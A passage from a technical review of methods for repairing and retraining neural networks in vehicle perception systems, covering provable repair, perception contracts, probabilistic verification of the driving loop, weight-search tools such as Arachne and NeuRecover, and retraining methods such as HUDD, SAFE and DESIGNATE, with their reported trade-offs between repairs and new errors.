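with $w = -1$ and $c = -0.5$. It outputs 0.25 at $x = -1.5$ and −0.25 at $x = -0.5$, and the specification requires both outputs to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. What makes this hard in a large network is the maximum, because a change in $w$ can switch the neuron off. The method therefore requires the neuron to stay on at both points, and the outputs become $-0.75w + c$ and $-0.25w + c$. These are linear in the unknown weights, so a standard solver can find the smallest change that works, which is $w = -0.4$ and $c = -0.2$. The outputs are then 0.1 and −0.1. Since the neuron stays on between the two points, the output follows a straight line there, and the guarantee covers every input in between. For regions with more dimensions, the method likewise makes the network linear across the region and then needs to check only the corners.

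The same example shows how breaks arise, because the network adds $c$ to its output for every input, including those outside the specification. At $x = 4$, where two other neurons are active, this unintentionally raises the output from 0.5 to 0.8.

"Architecture-preserving" means that only the weights change, so the repaired network is no larger than the old one, which matters on a vehicle's computer. REASSURE, an older method, adds an extra piece of network for each repaired region. With 500 such pieces, a digit-recognition network grew from about 150,000 weights to 318 million and took a minute to process one image.

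### Breaks outside the guarantee

Tao and colleagues repaired ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million weights, on 50 photographs that it had misclassified. The repair took 49 minutes, and the network then classified all 50 correctly, as the method guarantees. On the 50,000 standard test images, accuracy fell by 1.33 percentage points, a net loss of about 665 correct answers. The repaired network therefore misclassified at least that many images that it had previously classified correctly. For VGG19, which has 144 million weights, the corresponding minimum is 360.

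Repairing a network to guarantee safety in one region can create safety violations in another. Researchers repaired an aircraft network with 13,350 weights on 24 small boxes of inputs that contained violations of five safety properties. The repair also corrected all 169,625 unsafe points they had sampled outside the boxes. But of the 284 million sampled points where the old network had been safe, 0.6%, or about 1.7 million, became unsafe.

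They solved this by extending the specification to the entire valid input space. After they had divided that space into 27,600 regions, the calculation took 102 seconds. The resulting network provably satisfies all five properties throughout that space. SpecRepair had timed out on the same network and properties.

Such complete coverage is possible because the network has only five inputs. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, and each further dimension doubles that number, so a sixteen-dimensional box has 65,536. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tao and colleagues' method needs more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory for one sixteen-dimensional region. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 dimensions.

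Their own method, which avoids the corners, leaves the last layers unchanged and calculates a box of feature values for which those layers give the correct answer. It then trains the earlier layers to produce features in that box. A verifier checks the result with layer-by-layer bounds, and the method splits any region that fails into smaller ones. It repaired all 36 aircraft networks in their test, most of them within five seconds, while Tao and colleagues' method repaired eight.

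Ma and colleagues also tried both methods on traffic signs. When ten input values could vary, their method succeeded in all 20 attempts and the older method in 17. In a second test, an attacker had trained the network to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the image, and the task was to correct 50 such images. On one network, the older method corrected all 50 with a guarantee, but accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 97.5% to 19.8%. The new method kept it at 97.3%. Ma and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and the size of the drop depends on the network, since the older method still scored 92.4% on a different one. Developers could not have learned from the guarantee alone how much accuracy had been lost.

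Ten varying values are also very few for an image, because a change in daylight alters nearly all of the image's values at once. According to Ma and colleagues, exact verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of neurons and approximate verifiers can handle up to about 100,000, so the guarantees for the largest networks cover only listed images.

### The missing specification

Even with more computing power, a verifier could not check that a perception network detects every pedestrian. In the aircraft networks, "far away" and "slower" are ranges of input values, but the inputs of a perception network are pixels, and nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A formula that did so would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

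Researchers usually prove instead that small changes to a given image don't change the network's answer. This is useful, especially against deliberate interference. But a network could pass this test for every image in its training set and still miss a man carrying a ladder, because a picture of him is not a slightly altered copy of any of those images.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for such systems. Cheng had earlier worked on proof reuse, and both papers come from the European research project FOCETA. They cite the lack of specifications and point out that verification methods limit either the size of the network or the number of input values that may vary. They also think it unlikely that any network for a real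 task is free of errors, since failures are so easy to find.

They propose to aim for a statistical guarantee instead, based on the probability that the network $N$ gives a wrong answer in operation:

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \ne y(x)\}\; O(x)$$

Here $y(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, $O(x)$ is the probability of meeting that input, and the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Estimating $G$ requires labelled images that represent real driving, but no definition of a pedestrian. However, the guarantee is weaker because $G$, like average accuracy, does not reflect how serious each error is, and repaired cases can offset new errors in the total. Bensalem and colleagues therefore want the analysis to begin with the whole system, to establish what errors it can tolerate.

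### Contracts on perception error

A perception contract defines tolerable errors in terms of the vehicle's situation instead of pixels. For every true state $x$, such as a car 30 metres ahead, it gives a set $M(x)$ of outputs that the perception network may report. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) states two conditions. Conformance means that the network's output always lies in $M(x)$ in any weather and light within the agreed limits. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe if its controller receives any output in $M(x)$.

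This division suits updates well. The proof of correctness concerns the controller and the vehicle's motion and doesn't involve the network's weights, so it remains valid after an update. Engineers have to check only whether the new network conforms.

A contract can also expose a mismatch that testing the network alone would miss. In the earlier invented example, the planner adds two metres to every reported distance, and the car stops 1.5 metres short of that total. For a pedestrian at 30 metres, a contract for this planner would have to exclude any report above 29.5 metres. The new network's report of 30 metres is accurate but violates the contract.

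Conformance is the weaker part of the argument because Miao and colleagues only check it on data. Proving it for all images would again require defining that set of images. They also use the contract in reverse while the car is driving, with a second network that estimates which true states could have produced the current perception output. They trained this network on 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of the estimated states, such as the one with the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead.

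The correction was tested on simulated cruise control in 54 scenarios with different roads, weather and controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With real perception networks and no correction, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, all of them in fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the estimated set. The safety theorem's central assumption is that the set contains the true state, which held 91.2% of the time on separate test data. The estimates also describe the errors of one particular network, so engineers would need to collect new pairs after every update.

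### Analysing the whole driving loop

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, object that contracts cannot say how safe a system is when the network violates them. They assume that it will make errors and calculate how often these lead to an accident. They count how often the network reports output $y$ when the true state is $s$ under condition $e$, and turn the counts $C_e$ into probabilities:

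$$\alpha_e(s)(y) = \frac{C_e(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C_e(s,y')}$$

This table replaces the camera and the network in the analysis. Together with the controller and the vehicle's motion, it gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one time step. Standard tools can then calculate the probability of reaching a dangerous state, regardless of the network's size.

Watson and colleagues' main example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. It estimates the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, the worst-case probability of straying too far within 40 time steps is 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. When they pooled all the images into one table, the result was 31%, which is badly wrong for both conditions.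 In a second example, a simulated racing car with lidar, the worst-case failure probability was 7% on a track with four right turns and 34% on a track with four left turns.

Developers could repeat this analysis for every update by running the new network on the labelled images for each condition, replacing the tables, and recalculating. The recalculation took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and six minutes for the racing car. The result would show whether the new errors affect the vehicle's safety, which a list of breaks does not. A network that confuses two headings more often may still be safer if the controller steers almost the same way for both.

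The calculation treats the counted frequencies as exact, so rare errors that are missing from the images have a probability of zero. It also assumes that, for a given state, the perception error at each step is independent of the last one. But misses probably cluster, as they do with SMIRK's detector. An update that makes no more errors than the old version, but in longer runs, would therefore look equally safe in this analysis.

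## Experiments that change selected weights

Search-based methods such as Arachne need no formal specification. They use inputs the network gets wrong (failed inputs) and inputs it gets right (passed inputs), and try new values for a few weights until the network gets more of the failed inputs right without getting too many of the passed inputs wrong.

Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2023, and their developers tested them on networks and images they chose themselves. An independent comparison in December 2025 tested many of them under the same conditions, with less favorable results.

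### Finding the weights to change

Take a weight $w_{ij}$ that carries the output $o_i$ of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. Nakagawa and colleagues, who use a simplified version of NeuRecover, measure its influence in two ways:

$$\text{forward} = o_i\,w_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{backward} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

The forward influence is the signal that the weight passes on. The backward influence is the gradient, which is how fast the loss $L$ changes when the weight changes. Neither is enough alone, because a weight can carry a strong signal without contributing to the error, and a weight with a steep gradient may carry so little signal that only a large change would correct anything. Sohn, Kang and Yoo, who developed *Arachne*, suspect that such large changes damage other inputs. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.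 After repairs to weights chosen by gradient alone, the network gave 103 fewer correct answers out of 10,000, compared with 14 fewer when the weights were chosen using both measures.

The next step is to calculate both influences twice, once on the failed inputs and once on the passed ones. This gives four rankings of the weights. Let $S_f$ be the set of weights near the top of both rankings for the failed inputs, and $S_p$ the corresponding set for the passed inputs. Nakagawa and colleagues keep the weights that are in the first set but not in the second:

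$$W = S_f \setminus S_p$$

Suppose weights 1, 2 and 3 rank high on both measures for the failed inputs, and weights 3 and 4 do so for the passed inputs. The search may change weights 1 and 2 but must leave weight 3 unchanged. Weights 1 and 2 can still affect passed inputs, though less strongly, so this step reduces breaks without ruling them out.

The first version of Arachne used only failed inputs to select weights. The later version divides each weight's influence on failed inputs by one plus its influence on passed inputs. It then keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both measures, which left between 8 and 14 weights on average in the main tests. To check the ranking, Sohn, Kang and Yoo altered a single weight until at least 0.1% of the test answers changed, then checked where Arachne ranked it. The altered weight ranked above a randomly chosen other weight more than 99% of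 the time. This test was easy because only one weight had been altered, whereas many weights contribute to an ordinary misclassification.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent method, which first searches for the layers whose importance differs most between the faulty network and a clean one, then for neurons within those layers. If an update introduced the error, developers could use the old version as the clean network, but they have no such reference for an error that every version makes.

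### Searching for new values

A candidate repair is a list $x$ of new values, one for each chosen weight. The search has to try candidates and compare how many inputs each one repairs and breaks. These counts change in whole steps, so they have no useful gradient of the kind ordinary training follows.

NeuRecover and the first version of Arachne use particle swarm optimisation, which gives each candidate a velocity $v$:

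$$v_{t+1} = \chi\big(v_t + r_1(p - x_t) + r_2(g - x_t)\big) \qquad\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

Here $p$ is the best position this candidate has found and $g$ is the best any candidate has found. The random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ vary the pull towards each, and the constant $\chi$ keeps the movements from growing without limit. *NeuRecover* uses 200 candidates and up to 100 rounds, so one repair can require testing 20,000 networks.

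The later version of Arachne uses differential evolution, which builds a new candidate from three existing ones:

$$v = x_1 + F(x_2 - x_3)$$

If the three candidates set a weight to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, and $F$ is 0.5, the new value is 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.5. The search applies this step to most of the weights in the list and leaves the rest unchanged. The new candidate replaces an old one only if it scores at least as well. As the candidates become more alike, the steps get smaller.

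The methods also start their searches from different values. Nakagawa and colleagues start half their candidates at the network's original weights, which makes breaks less likely. Arachne draws all its starting values at random from a distribution fitted to the weights of the same layer.

### What the score rewards

Both searches depend on a score that balances repairs against breaks. Without its terms for the loss, the score that Nakagawa and colleagues use is

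$$\frac{N_{\text{patched}}}{|I_{\text{neg}}|} + \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{intact}}}{|I_{\text{pos}}|}$$

$I_{\text{neg}}$ is the set of failed inputs, and $N_{\text{patched}}$ is the number the candidate corrects. $I_{\text{pos}}$ is a sample of passed inputs, and $N_{\text{intact}}$ is the number the candidate still gets right. The factor $\alpha$ sets the importance of preserving old behaviour.

Suppose there are 20 failed inputs and 500 passed ones, and $\alpha$ is 6. Each repair then adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the score, and each break subtracts 6/500, or 0.012. A candidate with ten repairs and five breaks scores 0.50 + 5.94 = 6.44. A candidate with four repairs and no breaks scores 0.20 + 6.00 = 6.20, so the first ranks higher. Even with an $\alpha$ of 6, one repair offsets about four breaks. A break would outweigh a repair only if $\alpha$ were above 500/20, or 25.

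The 500 passed inputs are also only a sample. The winning candidate breaks five of them, or 1%, so if the old network gets 10,000 known inputs right, the candidate probably breaks about 100 of those while repairing ten failures.

Nakagawa and colleagues, who used these settings in a trial at Fujitsu, found that a higher $\alpha$ reduced both breaks and repairs. They also tried a strict rule that gives a candidate a score of zero if it breaks even one sampled input. Doubling the sample to 1,000 led to more breaks, which they attribute to the smaller penalty for each break, now 0.006. That explanation seems incomplete, because a sample twice as large should also contain about twice as many of a candidate's breaks, leaving the total penalty the same.

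Another weakness of the formula is that it gives every repair the same value, so the search favours cases that are easy to repair or that resemble many others, whether or not they are dangerous.

Arachne instead multiplies the score for failed inputs by $\alpha$. At the default value of 10, correcting one failure can count as much as breaking about ten correct predictions. Sohn, Kang and Yoo tested the effect on the most common error in CIFAR-10, cats misclassified as dogs. With $\alpha$ at 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With $\alpha$ at 1, both changes were below six points. The repair had apparently mainly moved the boundary between cats and dogs, without making the network much better at telling them apart. If the same happened with pedestrians and motorcyclists, a repair that reduced collisions with pedestrians would also make the network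 mistake more motorcyclists for pedestrians, causing more needless braking in front of following vehicles.

### What Arachne and NeuRecover achieved

When Sohn, Kang and Yoo used Arachne to try to correct a random tenth of a network's CIFAR-10 errors, it corrected 10.8% of them but introduced errors in 3.1% of previously correct answers. Their text gives the second figure as 0.31%, but only the 3.1% in their results table is consistent with the net loss. Over all 10,000 test images, this amounts to about 200 corrections and slightly more new errors.

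Arachne did much better when it repaired one type of error at a time. It corrected 83% of the cats misclassified as dogs in the images used for the repair, and 71% of the same errors in images it had not seen. Across fifteen combinations of network and error type, it removed 61.3% of errors in unseen images, compared with 10.2% for Apricot, an older method that retrains the network with guidance from several smaller training runs. Arachne's developers had cut Apricot's extra training from twenty passes through the data to five to save time, which made the comparison somewhat unfair.

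Arachne's results on German traffic signs varied widely between error types. It corrected all 13 examples of one type and none of another, and a third type became slightly more frequent. Most of the common error types had fewer than twenty examples to learn from. A vehicle network that is good enough to release should make few dangerous errors of any one type, so repairs to it may have to rely on similarly few examples.

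NeuRecover is designed to reduce breaks by using the network's training history. It compares the finished network with a snapshot saved one pass through the data earlier. It selects weights that changed a lot between the two versions and strongly influence inputs that the snapshot classified correctly but the finished network gets wrong. It then excludes weights that strongly influence inputs that improved. The idea is that an error should be easier to correct if the network once handled the input correctly. NeuRecover also differs in its choice of passed inputs, using those closest to being misclassified on the assumption that if these stay correct, inputs further from misclassification will too.

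NeuRecover's developers compared it with their own reconstruction of Arachne in 18 settings, which combined three image sets, three network designs and two training lengths. NeuRecover broke fewer previously correct classifications than the reconstruction in 12 settings, but it broke more in four of the six that used traffic signs. Overall accuracy fell in 11 of the 18 settings.

*NeuRecover* also reports a second experiment, which targeted one kind of error, such as cats misclassified as dogs. The table shows approximate results for one network on 10,000 test images, calculated from the paper's rates. Before the repair, the network misclassified 339 cats.

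| | Cats repaired | All repairs | Breaks | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NeuRecover** | 16 | 73 | 40 | +33 |
| **Arachne** | 113 | 202 | 301 | −99 |
| **Retraining** | 59 | 523 | 400 | +123 |

Retraining gives the best total, but it changed the answers for more than 900 images, many of them within the same class. NeuRecover causes by far the fewest breaks but corrects only 16 of the 339 targeted errors. Few breaks are an advantage if engineers have to examine every new failure and argue that it is acceptable, because 400 failures take ten times as much work as 40. But if one of the remaining errors could kill someone, a repair that corrects so few is of little use.

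NeuRecover also reports discussions about such repairs with practitioners from more than ten companies. They wanted to prioritize some errors, such as misreading a stop sign or mistaking another sign for permission to go ahead. Neither NeuRecover nor Arachne includes such priorities in its score.

### Separate repairs for separate risks

The first version of *Arachne* performed better on a single type of error than on a random mixture. *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues (2023), bases a method on this result. For each critical error type, the method separately finds the responsible weights and searches for new values. It then merges the fixes into one network, giving priority to errors with higher risk levels. Merging is delicate because two fixes may need different values for the same weight, and fixes that work separately may interfere with each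 other.

To set the priorities they needed agreed risk levels. In a press release from March 2023, 石川 and colleagues describe a prototype benchmark, which a working group that included practitioners from car companies drew up. The group analysed what each kind of misclassification could lead to on the road, sorted 12 error types into three risk levels, and combined them into a total risk score. The project's poster shows two of the entries, whose hazards and risk levels came up earlier. The new information is how often a network made each error and whether this was acceptable:

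| Error | Risk level | Error rate | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead classified as motorcyclist | 5 | 4% | Yes |
| Motorcyclist classified as pedestrian while another vehicle follows close behind the car | 3 | 35% | No |

The error with the lower risk level was the one that needed repair, because it was so frequent. If each error's contribution to the total were simply its risk level times its rate, the higher-level error would contribute 0.20 and the lower-level error 1.05. This difference would not show up in average accuracy or in a list of errors by severity alone.

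Li Calsi and colleagues tested their method on three networks with driving images and report that it did better than retraining and better than repair methods that ignore risk. Ishikawa and colleagues report that the merged network also outperformed networks repaired for all errors at once. Ishikawa led the project behind the benchmark and co-authored the method, so this was not an independent test. But the benchmark is a closer measure of safety than an error count.

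Two related methods address other limits of weight search. The weights responsible for an error can change as the search alters the network, so *Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023) repeats the localisation during the repair. The project's poster reports that the responsible weights did shift and that this method outperformed the ordinary one. *ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets the search change the structure of a block of layers as well as its weights. This permits a wider range of repairs and, according to its developers, also improves accuracy. In a vehicle, however, a different structure can change how long the network takes to run, and an old layer-by-layer safety proof no longer applies to it.

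### The December 2025 comparison

The developers' own results for these methods are hard to compare because each team chose different data and networks, and some used part of the test data for the repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods, including Arachne, NeuRecover and Distributed Repair, under the same conditions. The study used five image datasets with a different network for each, from an 8-layer network that classifies handwritten digits to a 249-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It used separate images for repair, for choosing the best version and for the final test, and ran each experiment three times.

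| Type of method | Old errors repaired | Test images broken | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retraining or fine-tuning (6 methods)** | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| **Changing chosen layers (2)** | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| **Changing chosen neurons' weights (8)** | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

On average, changing a few selected weights caused nearly as many new errors as retraining and repaired half as many existing errors. Retraining's advantage is somewhat smaller than these averages suggest, because they leave out five failed retraining attempts in which accuracy fell by more than 10%. You and colleagues reported no further results for those attempts.

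The averages also combine very different methods. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 test images and about 690 old errors, the reported rates give approximately these counts:

| Method | How it changes the network | Repairs | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenMuNN | Random mutations of suspicious weights | 0 | 0 |
| VERE | Weight changes guided by a verifier | 4 | 3 |
| Arachne | Search over selected weights | 37 | 38 |
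| NeuRecover | Search guided by training history | 47 | 68 |
| I-REPAIR | Gradient training of selected weights | 135 | 368 |
| HUDD | Retraining on images that resemble the failures | 250 | 240 |

The methods that kept other behaviour intact did so largely by changing very little. GenMuNN broke almost nothing on any of the five sets, but it repaired nothing on four of them. VERE worked with only one of the five networks. I-REPAIR broke more images than HUDD did by retraining and repaired fewer, so restricting an update to selected weights doesn't in itself protect old behaviour.

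Only 11 of the 63 combinations of method and network that produced results repaired more than 5% of the old errors without losing accuracy. Ten of those used retraining or fine-tuning. FSGMix, which fine-tunes on images varied to resemble the failures, was one of only three methods that never lost accuracy. On the largest network, it still introduced new errors on 3.5% of the test images, nearly 900 out of 25,000.

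As a further side effect, Arachne let attackers mislead each of the five repaired networks slightly more often with small changes to an image. You et al. suggest that Arachne fits the network too closely to the failed inputs that guide the repair.

NeuRecover could not run on the largest network because no training history was available. It failed on another network because successive training snapshots were too similar to show which weights were responsible. Fujitsu had not recorded the training history either, so Nakagawa and colleagues used the simplified version. A company that wants to be able to use NeuRecover has to save snapshots during training, before it knows of any error.

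Weight search did have an advantage in speed. Arachne took 19 minutes on CIFAR-10, whereas Apricot took 227 hours.

Distributed Repair was in the lowest group for overall accuracy, and broke between 0.75% and 3% of the images on the three sets where it could run. These results are weak evidence of how well it serves its main purpose. The comparison by You and colleagues gave priority to vehicle classes in sets of general photographs but then counted all errors equally, so a method that accepts several harmless errors to prevent one dangerous error would do badly. The same applies to some extent to Arachne and NeuRecover, whose best results came from repairing one specific error. The comparison shows that weight search is a poor way to reduce the total number of errors, but not whether it is a good way to remove a specific one. The main evidence for that still comes from the methods' developers.

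You et al. also tried keeping the old network and combining its answers with the repaired network's, for example by averaging their confidence scores. In the case they report in detail, this reduced breaks and kept accuracy relatively high. However, a car would have to run both networks on every image, which could use up the time it needs to react.

### From image classifiers to detectors in vehicles

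All 16 methods in the comparison classify images, as do nearly all the networks in the earlier experiments. These experiments show that changing a few weights can make hundreds of correct answers wrong, and that the number of new errors tends to rise with the number repaired. Detectors also use the same weights for many inputs, so there is no reason to expect them to behave differently, but the exact rates may not carry over.

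Network size is probably not the main obstacle. The 249-layer network has about eight million weights, close to the 7.5 million in SMIRK's detector. Arachne repaired only about 24 of the network's roughly 7,000 errors and introduced errors on about 28 other images. You et al. found that repair generally became less effective as networks became more complex, though their five networks also differ in their data and number of classes.

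A bigger difference is that a detector searches the whole image for objects. If a repair makes it accept one faint figure at the roadside, the same weights also make it more likely to accept posts and shadows everywhere else. If a detector examines 10,000 positions in each image and a repair adds one false detection per million positions, the repair would add one false detection every hundred images, or one every ten seconds at SMIRK's ten images a second. A classifier that gives one answer per image has no equivalent of this error, so the experiments could not have measured it.

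Some methods would also need changes before they could run on a detector. NeuRecover adjusts only fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Many current detectors, including the YOLO family, consist almost entirely of convolutional layers.

In a recent experiment, *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 inspect and edit the weights of four vision networks, including a detector. They had planted faults of the kind that can occur when engineers move a network to a new system, such as reversed colour channels or filters stored the wrong way round. The agent did not know which fault to look for or, in most rounds, whether there was one. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks and left all 21 intact ones alone. On the detector, however, it could reliably repair only two types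 of fault, both in how the network writes its outputs, such as box coordinates in the wrong order.

Repairing planted faults is a different task from teaching a network to recognise a pedestrian it has always missed. Each planted fault had a known correction, usually an exact one, whereas nobody knows in advance whether changing a few dozen weights could make the network detect the pedestrian without breaking something else. The agent would be more useful after an update, when engineers convert the new network for the vehicle's computer and may introduce faults like the planted ones. Even then, its advantage is mainly in cases where nobody knows which types of fault to look for. Li and colleagues later wrote a script using their knowledge of the fault types, and on the segmentation and detection networks it repaired 30 of 48 cases, compared with the agent's 33.

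Developers could also replace the count of correct images with a test of the whole vehicle. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Summary of Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this for networks that control machines. A test fails if the system violates its specification, and they search for weights that pass more tests. For a perception network, developers could score each candidate set of weights by how well it prevents collisions in simulated drives, so a long run of missed images would lower its score much more than a single miss. The difficulty is the amount of computation. Arachne's search can try up to 10,000 candidates, and if each needed only one minute of simulation, a single repair would take about a week on one computer.

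## Experiments that retrain on the failures

In the December 2025 comparison, retraining and fine-tuning repaired about twice as many errors as changing selected weights. But retraining needs far more data. Tests may find a few hundred images that the network gets wrong, which is often too few to train on, and those errors may have a dozen different causes. Engineers have to find out what the failures have in common, get more images like them, and train on those without causing too many errors on images the network previously got right.

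### Grouping failures by cause

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes HUDD, a method developed with IEE, a supplier of sensors that watch the driver and the car's interior. For each test image the network got wrong, HUDD works backwards from the network's answer and scores each neuron by how much it contributed. The scores for one layer form a heatmap. If two images have similar heatmaps, the network probably got them wrong for the same reason, even if their backgrounds differ. HUDD therefore groups the images by heatmap, starting with each image in its own group and repeatedly merging the most similar groups. It does this for each layer and uses the layer that gives the most compact groups.

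Engineers then look at about five images from each group and identify the cause of the failures. One of IEE's networks sorts a driver's gaze into eight directions. In some groups of failures, the gaze was close to the border between two directions, and more training images of such cases could help. In another group, the gaze was straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. Retraining cannot fix those failures unless engineers also add a class.

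To get training data, engineers collect a large pool of unlabelled images, and HUDD picks the ones whose heatmaps are closest to those of the failures. The number it picks for group $i$ is

$$U_i = 0.3\;T\,(1-a)\,\frac{c_i}{c}$$

where $T$ is the number of test images, $a$ the network's accuracy, $c_i$ the number of failures in the group and $c$ the number of all failures. The factor 0.3 reflects how much labelling the engineers can afford. The gaze network was 95.95% accurate on 132,630 test images, so people had to label about 1,600 images from a pool of 72,500. HUDD then duplicates images until all groups are the same size, which gives a rare cause as much training as a common one. It also gives a harmless cause as much as a deadly one, because the method has no risk levels.

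HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which a carmaker may not have if a supplier built it. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SAFE, a method that does not need this access. SAFE passes the failing images through a standard network trained on everyday photographs and groups them by the features that this network extracts. For the gaze images, this took three minutes, compared with the 65 minutes that HUDD needed for its heatmaps. SAFE's groups also covered 92% of the conditions known to cause gaze errors, compared with 71% for HUDD. When 19 doctoral students looked at five images from a group, they identified the common feature 89% of the time.

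Both studies retrained the same six networks, starting from their current weights and using the old training set plus the selected images. As a baseline, they labelled the same number of images, picked at random from the pool. The table gives test set accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gaze direction** | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 | 96.74 |
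| **Open or closed eyes** | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 | 96.29 |
| **Head position** | 44.07 | 66.30 | 68.13 | 69.58 |
| **Points on the face** | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 | 79.17 |
| **Traffic signs** | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 | 93.47 |
| **Glasses or no glasses** | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 | 97.14 |

Only the traffic-sign network processes images of the road. Retraining it on images chosen by SAFE raised its accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, but retraining on random images raised it by 11.1, so SAFE's selection added less than one point. Some of the gain may come from longer training rather than new images, because the networks had originally made only 10 to 13 passes through their training data. Neither study tested further training on the old data alone. Both studies also measured accuracy on the same test set whose failures guided the choice of images, which gives their methods an advantage over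 random selection.

Both studies report accuracy but not breaks. Some breaks must have occurred, because accuracy on gaze direction fell by 0.15 percentage points after retraining on random images. On 132,630 test images, that is about 200 more breaks than repairs. You et al. counted both for HUDD on CIFAR-10 and found that the numbers were nearly equal.

### Generating images of the dangerous situation

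HUDD and SAFE can select only from images already collected. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) presents DESIGNATE, a method that generates new ones. It places a car in a driving simulator, which outputs a map of the scene with the correct class of every pixel. A generative adversarial network, trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones, then turns the map into a realistic street image. The map also serves as the image's label, so nobody has to label it by hand.

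A search algorithm varies the car's position and direction, favouring scenes that the tested network handles badly and that differ from those already found. The network, DeepLabV3+, assigns a class to every pixel of a street photograph. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand measured how well it marks cars by intersection over union (IoU), the number of car pixels it marks correctly divided by the number of pixels that are car, that it marks as car, or both. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900 of them plus 100 pixels of road, the IoU is 900/1,100, or 0.82.

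They retrained the network ten times on 2,975 real photographs from the Cityscapes collection and up to 900 generated images, and tested it on other real photographs. For comparison, they also retrained it with different added images and without any.

| Images added for retraining | Median IoU | A quarter of images score no higher than | 5% of images score no higher than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original network, no retraining** | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
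| **None, only longer training** | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| **Old photographs with changed weather** | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| **Plain simulator images** | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| **DESIGNATE** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Longer training accounts for a quarter of the improvement in the median, and the new images account for the rest. The new images helped most where the network was worst. The original network had found no part of any car in at least 5% of the photographs. However, these figures compare whole distributions rather than individual photographs, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 on one photograph could be hidden by an equal improvement on another. They also cover only cars, so the retrained network could have become worse at marking pedestrians.

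The generator was trained on the same Cityscapes photographs as the tested network, so it can show familiar things from unfamiliar angles but has no basis for drawing kinds of vehicles that aren't in the photographs. It can also omit a car that is on the map, in which case the tested network would train on a wrong label. The method has only rules of thumb for filtering out such images.

### Replaying old examples

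HUDD and SAFE keep the complete old training set when they retrain, to preserve what the network already does well. For the traffic-sign network, this meant 29,416 old images and 1,860 new ones, including duplicates, so 94% of the retraining images were old. Developers who cannot retrain on everything can replay a stored sample of the old images instead.

*An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors* (Yue, 2023) compared such choices for detectors that fail on noisy, blurred or rainy images. Fine-tuning caused forgetting, and a mixture of clean and corrupted images worked better than corrupted images alone. Augmentation that combines several images into one improved the detection of small objects but worsened it for medium and large ones. The objects that appear large in a car's camera image are mostly the near ones, so this is a bad trade-off for emergency braking.

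Replay protects old behaviour only on average. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that ordinary training reduces the overall probability of error but places no constraint on individual samples. The network can therefore keep a low average penalty on the replayed images while getting some wrong that it previously got right. The paper also distinguishes a loss of accuracy from a loss of robustness, in which the new version becomes easier to mislead with manipulated images. A test on ordinary images would not detect a loss of robustness.

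### Penalising change

Developers can also make change itself costly. One way is to add a penalty for moving weights away from their old values:

$$\lambda \sum_j \Omega_j\,\big(\theta_j - \theta_j^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

Here $\Omega_j$ estimates how important weight $j$ is for old behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, one weight has an importance of 10 and another has an importance of 0.1. Moving the important weight by 0.2 adds 0.4 to the penalty, while moving the other by the same amount adds only 0.004, so training will mostly change the less important weight. The penalty needs no stored images during retraining, which helps if cost or privacy rules prevent a company from keeping them.

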